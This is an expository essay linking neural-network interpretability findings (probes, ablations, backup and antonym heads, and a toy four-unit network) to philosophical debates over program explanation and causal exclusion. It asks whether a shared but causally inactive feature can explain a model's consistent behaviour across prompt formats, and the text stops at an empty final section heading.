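# Explaining a neural network's consistent behaviour by shared features that do no causal work

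## Consistent behaviour across contexts and what it means for a feature to be inactive

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Its behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Trained networks often do the same thing in many contexts, where a context is the setting in which a network is given a task, such as the wording, format or language of a prompt. One natural explanation for this consistency is that the same feature of the network's internal state is present in every context. Researchers sometimes find such a feature that seems to play no part in producing the output. Whether it can still explain the consistency depends partly on how networks work and partly on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers argued over a version of this question well before modern language models existed.

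A language model, which is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, can be prompted for the opposite of a word in several ways. One prompt lists English words with their opposites, such as "stationary" with "moving" and "posterior" with "anterior", and stops after "hairy". Another does the same in French. A multiple-choice prompt puts the word "spherical" above four lettered options, and the right continuation is the letter beside "flat". Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used prompts of all these kinds to study how models represent such relations. The right outputs are an English word, a French word and a letter, but the relation between question and answer stays the same. Anyone who calls the behaviour consistent is therefore already describing it more abstractly than the text itself.

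Consistent behaviour across contexts is not guaranteed. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, starts from cases in which a model correctly answers a multi-step factual question in English but fails on the same question in another language. When a model does succeed across contexts, its consistency therefore needs explaining.

### The parts of a network

Each unit in a network has a number called its activation, and each connection between units has a number called its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Connectionism*, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that gives zero unless the sum reaches a threshold. The activation of unit $j$ is therefore $a_j = f(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i)$. Activations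 pass from an input layer of units through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, where the network's answer appears.

Training begins with random weights. The usual procedure, backpropagation, repeatedly compares the network's output on an example with the desired output and adjusts all the weights slightly to shrink the difference. Once training stops, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every prompt. A feature can therefore be either in the lasting weights or in the temporary activations.

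Most current language models are transformers, which keep a long list of activations for each word or word-piece in the text. Each layer adds its output to these lists. Layers are made up of multi-layer perceptrons, which work on one position at a time, and attention heads, which move information between positions. A head scores each available position for its relevance to the current one, then copies information from the high-scoring positions, usually in altered form. Occasionally, a head's job can be described in a few words. The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* identifies heads that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south", in models of various sizes.

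A feature is any property of the internal state that we can describe and, at least in principle, measure. It need not belong to a single unit. Units often respond to several unrelated things, and many features look more like directions in the space of activations, that is, patterns of high and low values across many units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the internals of networks, uses a stricter definition, on which strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with it. On that definition, a feature that does no causal work is close to a contradiction in terms, so asking whether such a feature can explain anything requires the looser definition.

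### Decoding and intervention

Researchers have two main ways to study a feature, and they answer different questions.

Decoding means reading a feature off the network's activity. For example, to test whether a layer carries information about the truth of a statement, researchers can run many true and false statements through the network, record the layer's activations and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to tell the true statements from the false ones. If the probe does well on new statements, that is evidence that the layer carries the information. But a powerful enough probe can succeed by learning the distinction itself, so one precaution is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Even a probe that passes every check shows only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from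 earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

Intervention means changing part of the activity and watching the output. A researcher can erase a feature. If a probe has found that the feature lies along a direction $w$, the state $h$ becomes

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

which removes the part of the state that points along $w$ and leaves the rest alone. Or the researcher can copy activations from one run of the network into another, a method known as activation patching, and see whether the output follows the copied part.

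Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of intervention in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed a group of features that stood for Texas and switched on a group that stood for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap showed that the answer depended on the information about Texas, whereas a probe could have shown only that the information was present.

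An intervention that changes the network's output is more informative than one that doesn't. If removing a feature leaves the output unchanged, the feature may have no causal effect on the output, or the network may carry the same information elsewhere.

### Three explanations of the consistency

A model that gives opposites correctly in English, in French and by multiple choice may be using a single mechanism every time. The early layers would turn each prompt into a common internal form, a shared component would find the opposite, and the later layers would put the result into the right language or format. The component that finds the opposite would then be a common causal factor, meaning one internal state or mechanism that helps produce every instance of the behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues report something close to this for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. *Tracing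 Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) suggests how the last stage might work. A small set of features in the final layers encodes the language, and the researchers could switch the output language by intervening on those features.

Perhaps the model instead has several mechanisms that share only an abstract property. The heads that produce the French answer might differ from those that produce the multiple-choice letter, yet both groups might follow the same procedure or carry the same information about how the two words are related. Barez and colleagues find support for the claim that separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, and less support for the stronger claim that their internal representations also converge. Two mechanisms inside one network could likewise use similar algorithms with different representations. But the shared property must be more than "produces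 opposites" to explain anything, because the fact that all the mechanisms produce opposites is what we wanted to explain.

Experiments on how models recognise a task suggest there may be no single answer to whether they use one mechanism or several. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, prompted models to do the same tasks in two ways. To get the capital of Egypt, for instance, they either listed other countries with their capitals or gave a written instruction. For each kind of prompt, they picked out the twenty attention heads that contributed most to the right answers. In the smaller Llama models they examined most closely, the two lists had seven heads in common, and in the larger ones only four. But *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies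 other components that models use across several prompting styles, and whose outputs describe the task when translated into vocabulary. Both findings could be true, since a model may use a common part for one stage of a task and separate parts for another.

The most deflationary explanation is that the network has several mechanisms linked only by their training history. On this account, training produced right answers in English, in French and in multiple choice through whatever mechanism worked in each case. This is easy to imagine because backpropagation measures the gap between actual and desired output and places no requirement on the route from input to output. Even a single prompt can involve more than one route. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut to the answer operating alongside the two-step path through Texas. A network that can have two routes to one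 answer in one context can also have unrelated routes to similar answers in different contexts.

Interventions can help researchers detect a common mechanism. Disabling a common mechanism should make the model fail in English, French and multiple choice alike, whereas damaging one of several separate mechanisms should cause failures only in its own context. It is harder to tell whether separate mechanisms share an abstract property or only a common origin. Researchers cannot remove an abstract property as they would a component, so they must first specify the property and then check that each mechanism has it.

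### Four senses of "not causally active"

A feature that is the same in every context but appears to do nothing is an awkward case. Opiełka and colleagues found an example when studying opposites and other relations. The attention heads that represented a relation most consistently across formats were largely different from the heads that drove the answers. Someone who favours the abstract-property explanation may want to cite such a feature, while someone who insists on a common causal factor will want to exclude it. But "does nothing" can mean at least four things.

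Suppose a lift has an alarm that sounds whenever the load exceeds 600 kilograms. This morning the load was 655 kilograms and the alarm went off. The 655 kilograms pressed on the sensor, and being over 600 added no further force, but any other load over 600 would have had the same result. "Over 600 kilograms" is a higher-level property, and the load of exactly 655 is its realiser, the specific lower-level state in which the property consists on this occasion. A higher-level feature of a network may be inactive in the same way. Suppose that representing the antonym relation consists in one pattern of activations when the prompt is in English and a very different pattern when it is multiple choice. Those patterns, together with the weights, produce the output, and the higher-level feature makes no causal contribution of its own. Features of this kind are well suited to what the philosophers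 Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call program explanation.

A by-product is inactive simply because nothing uses it. A car's odometer gives a good reading of the distance travelled, but neither the engine nor the wheels depend on it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the equivalent in a transformer that counts black shapes in an image. The network divides the image into patches and takes its answer from a separate summary position. In the final layers, a probe trained on the patches that contain shapes could recover the total count more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count, the answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, but replacing the activations at the same positions could change the answer. Huang and Chang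 tentatively suggest that by the final layers the attention heads no longer carry the count to the summary position.

A feature can also be only partly a by-product. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a model's activity into thousands of features and studied a probe that decodes truth from that activity. They ranked the features separately by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many features they removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random sets flipped 1 per cent. The probe-only features therefore had little effect on the answers, though apparently more than none.

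A standby feature would take over if the usual part failed, like a hospital's emergency generator, which supplies no current while the mains is working. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, discuss an example in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The prompt mentions Mary and John, has John give a drink to someone, and stops where "Mary" should follow. Three attention heads play a large part in producing the name. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured by the gap between their output scores, is originally 2.57. Removing the three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

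Standby features are hard to detect by experiment. If a backup generator is disconnected while the mains is on, the lights stay on whether or not the generator works. Gong and colleagues prove a corresponding result for networks. A perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part on every measure of individual parts taken while the network is intact. To find such backups, they remove the primary heads first and then check which other parts have become more important.

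However, these heads may not really be on standby. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many apparent backups are counterweights, already active in the intact network and opposing the main part. Removing the main part gives only one point of comparison, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of its signal, $\lambda$, from 1 (intact) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). If a part switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise as the signal weakens. Instead, the contribution of most of the parts they tested followed a straight line, $E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$, where $\mathrm{own}$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is a fixed slope. A negative slope marks a counterweight, whose support for the answer grows as the main signal weakens. In the GPT-2 small example, seven of the ten heads that their intervention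 could reach fitted this pattern, and all seven were counterweights. If the paper is right about those heads, they were never inactive. The standby sense would remain a coherent idea, but with fewer clear instances than the literature on self-repair suggests.

Finally, a stored feature is present in the weights but not used for the current prompt. A cookbook still contains its recipe for onion soup while the cook makes an omelette from another page. Likewise, when a model supplies "cold" as the opposite of "hot", its weights still contain whatever allows it to name the capital of Texas. Unlike a standby feature, which would help with the current prompt if another part broke down, a stored feature would be used only for a different prompt. Recipes have separate pages, but a network may store many items in the same weights, so the weights that store an unused fact may still help produce the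 current answer.

Much of the disagreement about inactive features comes from people using these different senses, which can lead them to opposite conclusions about the same experiment. Changing a by-product does not change the output. Changing a higher-level feature may well do so, because nobody can change it without changing its realiser. For example, reducing the load in the lift to 590 kilograms stops the alarm. A philosopher can therefore call a feature inactive even though it passes the experimenter's usual test for being active. When an experimenter reports that a feature is "not causal", the claim is usually that an intervention on it made little or no difference, which leaves open whether the feature is a by-product or on standby. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads with the consistent representation may belong to a backup circuit, but also that they may detect the task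 before other heads carry it out, in which case they would not be inactive at all.

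## Program explanation and process explanation

People would explain the lift alarm by saying that the load was over 600 kilograms, although a load of exactly 655 kilograms pressed on the sensor. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended explanations like this in a 1990 paper, since reprinted as *Program Explanation* (2024). Their examples include a glass, a peg, a flask of water and a lump of uranium. In each case, the problem is how a property can belong in a causal explanation when a different property did the causing.

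Pettit mainly used the answer in the philosophy of mind. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining. Her belief is also a state of her brain, and the physical properties of that state seem to be enough to move her arm. If the belief's content (what it is about) also moved her arm, the action would have two complete causes, and so would every other action. *Beyond Program Explanation* (2007) criticises Pettit's solution but shares his view that double causation on this scale is implausible. Yet if the belief's content contributed nothing, it is hard to see why mentioning the belief explains anything.

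### Three assumptions about causes

Jackson and Pettit start from three assumptions that they find plausible and do not question.

The first is that a causal explanation must direct us to a causally relevant property of whatever it cites. An explanation of why a glass broke, for example, has to cite a property of the glass that mattered, such as its fragility. Mentioning only the glass, or an irrelevant property such as the maker's name on the base, isn't enough.

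The second is that a property can be causally relevant by being causally efficacious. A property is efficacious when the effect occurs at least partly because something has that property. If a red brick breaks a window, the brick's mass and speed are efficacious, but its colour isn't.

The third assumption gives a test for when a property is not efficacious. A property $F$ is not efficacious in producing an effect $e$ if there is some other property $G$ for which three conditions all hold:

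1. $F$ is efficacious in producing $e$ only if $G$ is.
2. The presence of $F$ does not help to produce the presence of $G$, in the way that $G$ helps to produce $e$.
3. The presence of $F$ does not combine with the presence of $G$ to help produce $e$.

The first condition alone would rule out far too much. In a row of dominoes, a push on the first domino brings down the last one only if the fall of the middle one does too, so the push meets the first condition. But the push helps to produce the fall of the middle domino, so it fails the second condition and the test does not rule out its efficacy. Similarly, when two people push a car that neither could move alone, each push works only if the other does, but the two combine, so neither meets the third condition. The test therefore rules out only a property that depends on another property for its efficacy but neither helps to produce that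 property nor combines with it to produce the effect.

Suppose a fragile glass breaks when someone knocks it. The bonds in its molecular structure give way under a small force, and its fragility could be efficacious only if that structure was. But the fragility didn't bring the structure about, in the way that pushing the first domino in a row brings about the fall of a middle one. Nor did it add anything to what the weak bonds contributed. So it seems that the molecular structure was efficacious and the fragility was not.

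Jackson and Pettit's other cases follow the same pattern. A square peg won't go through a round hole whose diameter equals the peg's side. If the side is 10 millimetres, the peg measures about 14 millimetres from corner to corner, so when it is centred over the hole, each corner extends about 2 millimetres past the edge. The solidity of those particular corners against those particular parts of the rim stops the peg, and its squareness exerts no additional force.

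When a sealed flask cracks because the water inside it is boiling, a particular molecule hits the glass with enough momentum to break a bond. The temperature of the water as a whole adds no further force. Similarly, when a piece of uranium gives off radiation because some of its atoms are decaying, the radiation comes from the decay of particular atoms, and the general fact that some atoms are decaying adds no further radiation.

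### The fourth assumption and why they reject it

These results cause no trouble until we add a fourth assumption, that a property can be causally relevant only by being efficacious. This is easy to assume, since it seems odd to say that a property mattered causally to an effect without helping to cause it. But if we add it to the other three, "the glass broke because it was fragile" is no longer a causal explanation, because a causal explanation has to cite a causally relevant property, relevant properties would all have to be efficacious, and fragility isn't. The explanations that cite squareness, boiling and decay would fail for the same reason, as would many explanations in biology, psychology and economics, which rarely mention the most specific properties involved.

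We have to drop one of the four assumptions or give up all those explanations. Dropping the first would let causal explanations cite properties with no causal relevance, which would make it hard to say what is wrong with mentioning the maker's name. Dropping the third would let fragility be efficacious, but the fragility and the molecular structure would then each seem to produce the same effect. Jackson and Pettit drop the fourth, holding that a property can be causally relevant without being efficacious if it stands in the right relation to a property that is.

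They claim only that an explanation can be causal without naming what produced the effect. They don't deny that something efficacious produced the breakage, or that a causal explanation depends on there being such a thing.

### What it means to program for an effect

If some of the atoms in a piece of uranium are decaying, there must be particular atoms that are decaying, and those atoms will produce radiation. The general property of having some decaying atoms doesn't produce the radiation, but its presence ensures that a property that does produce it is also present. Jackson and Pettit say that the general property "programs for" the effect.

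The term "program explanation" comes from an analogy with computers. A program can ensure that a machine will print a list of names in alphabetical order, while electrical states inside the machine cause the list to be printed. The analogy can mislead in two ways. First, a neural network is itself a computer program, but a program explanation of its behaviour doesn't cite its code. Second, running a program on a machine looks like an ordinary causal process, as *Beyond Program Explanation* points out, whereas programming for an effect is supposed to be non-causal. For example, when particular atoms decay, the fact that some atoms are decaying doesn't cause those atoms to decay, but consists in their decaying.

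The most exact definition comes from Pettit, in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, which he published in 2017. A higher-level property programs for an effect when the property's actual realiser gives rise to the effect and any other possible realiser at the same level would have done so too. Write $R(F)$ for the set of possible realisers of $F$ at some lower level, and $r^*$ for the one that is actually present. Then $F$ programs for $e$ if and only if

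$$r^* \text{ produces } e, \quad \text{and every } r \in R(F) \text{ would have produced } e.$$

Strictly, Pettit says that each realiser produces a realiser of the effect, because the effect can also be higher-level. For example, a glass can break into many different sets of pieces, and each of these outcomes counts as the glass breaking.

The first half of the definition ties the property to what actually caused the effect, and the second concerns what would have happened with a different realiser. A property can meet the first half and fail the second. For example, the load in the lift was over 500 kilograms, and the particular load that made this true set off the alarm. But a load of 550 kilograms would also have been over 500 and would not have set it off, so "over 500 kilograms" doesn't program for the alarm, whereas "over 600 kilograms" does.

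In 1993, Pettit had defined a programming property more loosely, as one that "ensures or at least probabilifies, in a non-causal way", the presence of lower-level properties that produce the effect. *Beyond Program Explanation* quotes the three conditions he set. First, any instance of the higher-level property must non-causally involve some lower-level properties. Second, all or most of those lower-level properties must generally produce effects of the relevant kind in the circumstances. Third, the ones actually present must have produced this effect.

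The boiling water example shows why the difference matters. The water's temperature is realised by the combined motion of all its molecules. Almost any such motion will include a molecule that hits the glass hard enough to break a bond, but a few possible motions won't. The boiling therefore programs for the crack on the looser definition but not on the strict one. The looser definition seems better here, since we would still explain a cracked flask by the boiling water even though some arrangement of molecules, which will probably never occur, would have left the glass intact. It also fits trained networks better, because their behaviour usually has exceptions.

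The water and the peg raise a smaller difficulty about what counts as a realiser. The decay of some atoms consists in the decay of these particular atoms. But a peg's squareness doesn't consist in two or more of its corners catching on a rim, since a square peg lying in a drawer is just as square. *Beyond Program Explanation* sets both cases aside because in neither does a property program for its own realisers. The peg can still fall under Pettit's definition if we take the realiser to be the whole arrangement of the peg's matter and treat the hole as part of the circumstances. Any arrangement that makes the peg square, with sides of that length, will then keep it out of that hole. Circumstances matter in every case, since even fragility programs for a breakage only when something knocks the glass.

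Programming is a relation between properties in the world, so it holds whether or not anyone has noticed it. People often cite a general property for convenience, because they don't know the specific one, as when someone reports that "a fuse" has blown without knowing which. If the general property programs for the effect, citing it is still informative after they learn the specific one.

### What each explanation tells us

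A process explanation cites the efficacious properties that produced an effect, for example by naming the atoms that decayed or describing the molecule that struck the glass. A program explanation cites a higher-level property whose presence ensured that some efficacious property would be there to produce the effect. Both explanations can be true of the same event, and Jackson and Pettit don't ask us to choose between them.

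A program explanation and a process explanation can each contain information that the other lacks. Suppose a physicist could list every atom in the uranium that decayed during one second and trace the radiation back to each of them. That list would give the full history of what actually happened, but it would not show whether the radiation depended on those particular atoms. The program explanation adds that there would still have been radiation if other atoms had decayed instead, but it leaves out which atoms decayed, where they were and when.

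Someone with a process explanation can also have information about alternatives. If they knew which atoms decayed, and that all atoms of that isotope behave alike, they could work out that a different set would have produced the same radiation. But they would then have discovered that "some atoms are decaying" programs for the radiation, and so reached the program explanation by another route. A person could know the full history of what happened without having this information, because the history doesn't contain it.

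Fragility is an exception. A thing is fragile if it has some property that makes it break when lightly knocked, so anyone who knows that the glass broke under a light knock because of its molecular structure already knows that it was fragile. The program explanation also implies that the glass would still have broken if a different structure had made it fragile, but this follows from the meaning of "fragile" and is true of any fragile thing. With the uranium, it took a discovery about atoms to show that one set of them would have the same effect as another.

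The exception matters for networks because we can easily define a feature the way we define fragility. Suppose a researcher explains a model's correct answers by saying that the model is, in every context, in a state that leads it to produce opposites. That feature programs for the answers, since any state that realised it would lead to an opposite. But anyone who already knew how the model got its answer in each context would learn nothing from this explanation. A feature like "at least two units are active" is more useful, because we can identify it without mentioning the output and then test whether it ensures the output.

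### A network with four hidden units

A very small network shows how this could apply to consistent behaviour. It has four hidden units, each of which is either on, with an activation of 1, or off, with an activation of 0. Each has a connection to a single output unit with a weight of 1. The output unit fires when its total input is above 1.5:

$$a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 > 1.5.$$

Context A switches on hidden units 1 and 2, and context B switches on hidden units 3 and 4. The total input is 2 in both contexts, so the output unit fires in both. The process explanation involves units 1 and 2 in context A and units 3 and 4 in context B, with no hidden unit in common. The contexts do share the feature "at least two hidden units are active", which ensures that the output unit fires.

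One could object that the output unit receives a total input of 2 in both contexts, and that this total seems to be what makes it fire. If so, the network does have a shared cause, but outside the hidden units. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether the sum is itself a cause or only a description of several causes taken together, which a later section discusses. The hidden units are enough to show how programming works.

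First, the feature fails the test for efficacy. In context A, let $F$ be "at least two hidden units are active" and let $G$ be "units 1 and 2 are active". $F$ could be efficacious only if $G$ was. $F$ didn't switch on units 1 and 2, because the context did. $F$ didn't combine with them either, because they each contributed 1 to the total, which already makes 2 and leaves nothing for $F$ to add. The same reasoning applies to units 3 and 4 in context B.

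Second, the feature meets the strict definition of programming. Four units that can each be on or off have 16 possible patterns. In 11 of them at least two units are on: six patterns with two units on, four with three and one with all four. The total input is at least 2 in all 11, so every possible realiser of the feature makes the output unit fire. (In the remaining five patterns it stays silent, which bears on a rival account that looks for properties that make a difference to an effect.)

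This gives the program explanation a testable consequence. Neither context switches on units 1 and 3 together. If the feature programs for the output, forcing those two units on and the others off should make the output unit fire, and in this network it would. The records from contexts A and B aren't enough to show whether the feature programs for the output, because they cover only two of the 11 patterns.

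A network can behave the same way in both contexts and still fail this test. If we lower the weights from units 1 and 3 to 0.7 and leave the other two at 1, the total input is 1.7 in both contexts, so the output unit still fires in both. But units 1 and 3 together supply only 1.4, which is too little to make the output unit fire. The feature still has 11 possible realisers, but only 10 of them work. It therefore no longer programs for the output by Pettit's 2017 definition, though it probably does by his 1993 definition, since most of its realisers produce the effect. A researcher who looked only at contexts A and B would have no reason to suspect this difference between the two networks.

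Choosing a narrower feature, such as "at least two hidden units are active, including unit 2 or unit 4", would restore the strict verdict, because every realiser of that feature makes the output unit fire. This repair is harmless in a network this small, but in a large one a researcher might have to add a clause for each new exception. With each clause, the feature would get closer to "whatever makes the output unit fire", which explains about as much as fragility does. So a program explanation is more informative when the feature has few exceptions and can be stated simply without reference to the output.

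The four-unit network also helps to separate a programming feature from a by-product. If we restore the original weights, we can add a fifth hidden unit that turns on whenever at least two of the other four are on, and give its connection to the output unit a weight of 0. Unit 5 is active in both contexts, and a researcher who decoded its activity could predict the output perfectly in every ordinary run. But its activity doesn't give rise to the output. Forcing unit 5 on while the other four are off leaves the output unit off, and switching unit 5 off in context A leaves the output unit on. Unit 5's activity therefore fails even the first half of Pettit's definition.

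"Unit 5 is active" and "at least two of the first four units are active" are both shared features that researchers can decode, and neither is efficacious. Only the second programs for the output. An experimenter can silence unit 5 without changing anything else, but can remove the second feature only by switching off units that are driving the output.

Program explanation is therefore of limited help with the consistent attention heads that Opiełka and colleagues found. Those heads are largely separate from the ones that drive the answers, so they are more like unit 5 than like the count of active units. If nothing that produces the answer uses them, Jackson and Pettit's argument gives no reason to count their activity as causally relevant. To apply the argument, one would need to find a higher-level feature of the heads that do drive the answers and show that other ways of realising it would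 also lead to the right answers.

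## Whether a property that does no causal work can explain

Jackson and Pettit held that a property can matter causally without producing anything. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim disagreed. He thought we might learn something about an effect's causes from such a property, but the property could not causally explain the effect. Kim's argument was about mental properties, such as wanting a peach, but it applies to any higher-level property that several lower-level states can realise, including a feature of a network.

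### Kim's exclusion argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the argument as a conflict between four claims, each of them plausible:

1. Some events have mental causes.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The mental causes of behaviour are distinct from its physical causes.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at any one time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination.

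Suppose Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. The movement of her arm is a physical event, so some series of events in her nerves and muscles is sufficient for it. Her desire seems distinct from any particular brain state, because different states could realise the same desire, just as a human and a shark can both be hungry for fish. But if the desire and the brain state are distinct and each is sufficient for the movement, claim 4 is false.

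The exception for overdetermination doesn't help, because it requires independent causes and Jennie's desire depends on the state of her brain. A house fire is overdetermined if, for example, a lit match falls into the rubbish just as lightning strikes the roof. Calling the desire a partial cause doesn't help either, because Kim takes claim 4 to rule out any other cause alongside a sufficient one. He concludes that either the desire is nothing more than a physical state or it doesn't cause the movement. He thought the argument needed very little philosophical theory. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (Beakley, 2002) quotes him as saying that it arises from "the very notion of causal explanation".

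Claim 2 is easier to accept for a network than for a person, because all the activations at one layer, together with the weights of the later layers, determine the output scores. If different patterns of activations realise the antonym relation in English and in multiple choice, the relation is distinct from both patterns. Each pattern would then be sufficient for its own answer, so by claim 4 the relation would cause neither answer. Jackson and Pettit would agree that the relation produces neither answer, but they disagree with Kim about whether it can still explain them.

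### Whether information about causes is enough

Kim thought that a property that does no causal work cannot explain. Demeter (2002), in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, traces this answer to a principle Kim called explanatory realism: citing C causally explains E only if C and E really stand in a causal relation. Kim wrote that anything weaker would "merely cheapen the idea of causal explanation". On this view a programming property has only "informational relevance", because mentioning it tells us something about whatever caused the effect. Someone who had the complete lower-level explanation would gain nothing from hearing about the property.

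This last claim looks too strong. A complete history of the uranium's decay doesn't include the fact that other atoms would have produced the same radiation. But Kim could accept that this is extra information and still deny that it is a causal explanation.

Kim also thought that program explanation was really his own earlier model, supervenient causation, in which one higher-level property causes another only in the sense that the first's realiser causes the second's. Demeter argues that the two models differ. In Kim's, a thing's higher-level properties depend entirely on its own parts, whereas Jackson and Pettit designed theirs for beliefs whose content depends partly on the believer's surroundings. This could matter for networks, since whether a pattern of activations stands for Texas may depend partly on the texts the network learned from. Demeter suggests that a property is causally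 relevant if its presence raises the chance of the effect. That would answer Kim, but only by giving the property a causal role of its own, which is more than Jackson and Pettit needed.

Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, is more willing to accept that some properties only give information about causes. Her subject is functional properties, which we define by their typical causes and effects. If being in pain means being in some state that typically makes people say "ouch", then counting the pain as a cause alongside that state counts the same cause twice. But Beebee follows the philosopher David Lewis, who held that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. "She was in pain" does this, because it rules out that she said "ouch" to get sympathy or because she was acting in a play. Likewise, saying that a model is in a state that typically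 leads it to produce opposites would explain its answer a little, because it would rule out, for example, that the model just copied the word from earlier in the prompt.

*Non‐committal Causal Explanations* (2010) also defends explanations that inform us about causes by citing a property that may have no causal role. However, it argues that program explanations cover only a narrow range of cases, because the meaning of the words alone must identify a set of possible causes. For example, anyone who understands "the lift had more than ten people in it" knows that eleven or twelve people would count. "Soluble in water" fails this test because people can understand it without knowing anything about molecular structure. For such cases the paper proposes "causal orientation" explanations, which tell us what kind of step the causal path went through without specifying what lay behind it. By the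 paper's standard for program explanations, "at least two hidden units are active" can give one, but "the model represents the antonym relation" probably can't, because its meaning doesn't tell us which activations would count.

Other critics object to the idea of programming itself. On its most promising reading, a property is causally relevant if the effect would have been the same whichever realiser had been present. The critics argue that this condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for causal relevance. It may not be sufficient because every load of over 600 kilograms on a Tuesday sets off the lift alarm, so the property of being such a load programs for the alarm, even though the day of the week is irrelevant. It may not be necessary either. When two weights in the four-unit network were lowered to 0.7, having at least two units active no longer guaranteed the output, but the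 number of active units still mattered.

Boström, Leonhard and Steinmetz (2016), in *Playing Pong with the Mind*, apply the program model to the video game Pong. A ball appears to bounce off a paddle, but the images don't push each other, and the computer calculates where everything goes. They argue that the model implies causation even where, intuitively, one event is merely a by-product. Whether it does seems to depend on what we take to realise the ball's hitting the paddle. A pattern of lit pixels doesn't produce the bounce, so if that is the realiser, the hit doesn't program for the bounce, whereas a state of the computer's memory does produce it. Anyone who says that a feature programs for a network's output therefore has to specify which internal states realise the feature.

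### Accounts on which the higher-level property is a cause

Some philosophers think Jackson and Pettit were wrong to agree that higher-level properties do no causal work. Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It sees a crimson target and pecks. Being crimson was sufficient for the peck, so by Kim's reasoning the target's redness did not cause it. Yablo thinks redness is the better candidate for the cause, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target. In his view, a cause should be proportional to its effect, neither too specific nor too general.

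List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, describe how Yablo makes this precise. A property $F$ screens off another property $H$ from an effect if the effect would still occur with $F$ present and $H$ absent. $F$ is proportional to the effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself and no more general version screens it off. Redness screens off crimson, because the pigeon would peck at a target that was red but not crimson. Being coloured doesn't screen off redness, because the pigeon would ignore a blue target.

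James Woodward holds, roughly, that one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Researchers test features of a network in the same way. He discusses an experiment in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons that encode a monkey's intention to reach. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict, with 67.5 per cent accuracy, which of eight targets the monkey would reach for. Many different firing patterns give the same average. If a different pattern had realised the same intention, the monkey would presumably have reached for the same target, but with a different intention it would have reached elsewhere. The intention therefore seems a better candidate for the cause than the exact firing pattern. The decoding accuracy alone doesn't establish this conclusion, which depends on the claims about what the monkey would have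 done.

List and Menzies, whose paper appeared in 2009, turn the same idea into a general test. $F$ makes a difference to $G$ if

$$F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} G \quad \text{and} \quad \neg F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg G,$$

where $A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B$ means that $B$ holds in all the situations most similar to the actual one in which $A$ holds. Suppose that a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. "More than 50 milligrams" is too general, because a dose of 100 wouldn't have worked. "Exactly 150 milligrams" is too specific, because the patient would also have recovered on 200. "At least 150 milligrams" passes both parts of the test.

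If causes are difference-makers, Kim's exclusion principle is false, because a property can be sufficient for an effect without being its cause. List and Menzies consider a revised principle, that a property and its realiser can't both make a difference to the same effect. They prove that this is true of some systems and false of others. Suppose a higher-level property makes a difference to an effect. Its realiser also makes a difference if the effect would disappear whenever a slightly different realiser replaced it. But if the effect would still occur after some such replacement, only the higher-level property makes a difference. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. A lower-level cause can also exclude a higher-level one. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson things, crimson would make a difference and redness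 would not.

Kim replies that by causation he means the production of an effect, which is more than the effect's depending on something. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained production clearly, and that it can't just mean sufficiency. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not getting pregnant, but it doesn't cause it. Their objection seems weaker for networks, where we can at least list the multiplications and additions that lead to an output. Which calculations produced an output and which properties it depended on are different questions, and someone can reasonably ask both.

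Beebee thinks the difference-making approach is promising but warns that it lets in too many properties. When Jagbir smiles at Jake, Jake smiles back. Jagbir also has the property of smiling or climbing Everest. If she had done neither, Jake wouldn't have smiled, so this property also passes the difference-making test. The same problem arises if a researcher lists all the internal states that lead to correct answers, joins them with "or" and calls the result a feature. That feature may pass the test without revealing anything the states have in common. We therefore need an independent restriction on which properties count.

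### Programming without making a difference

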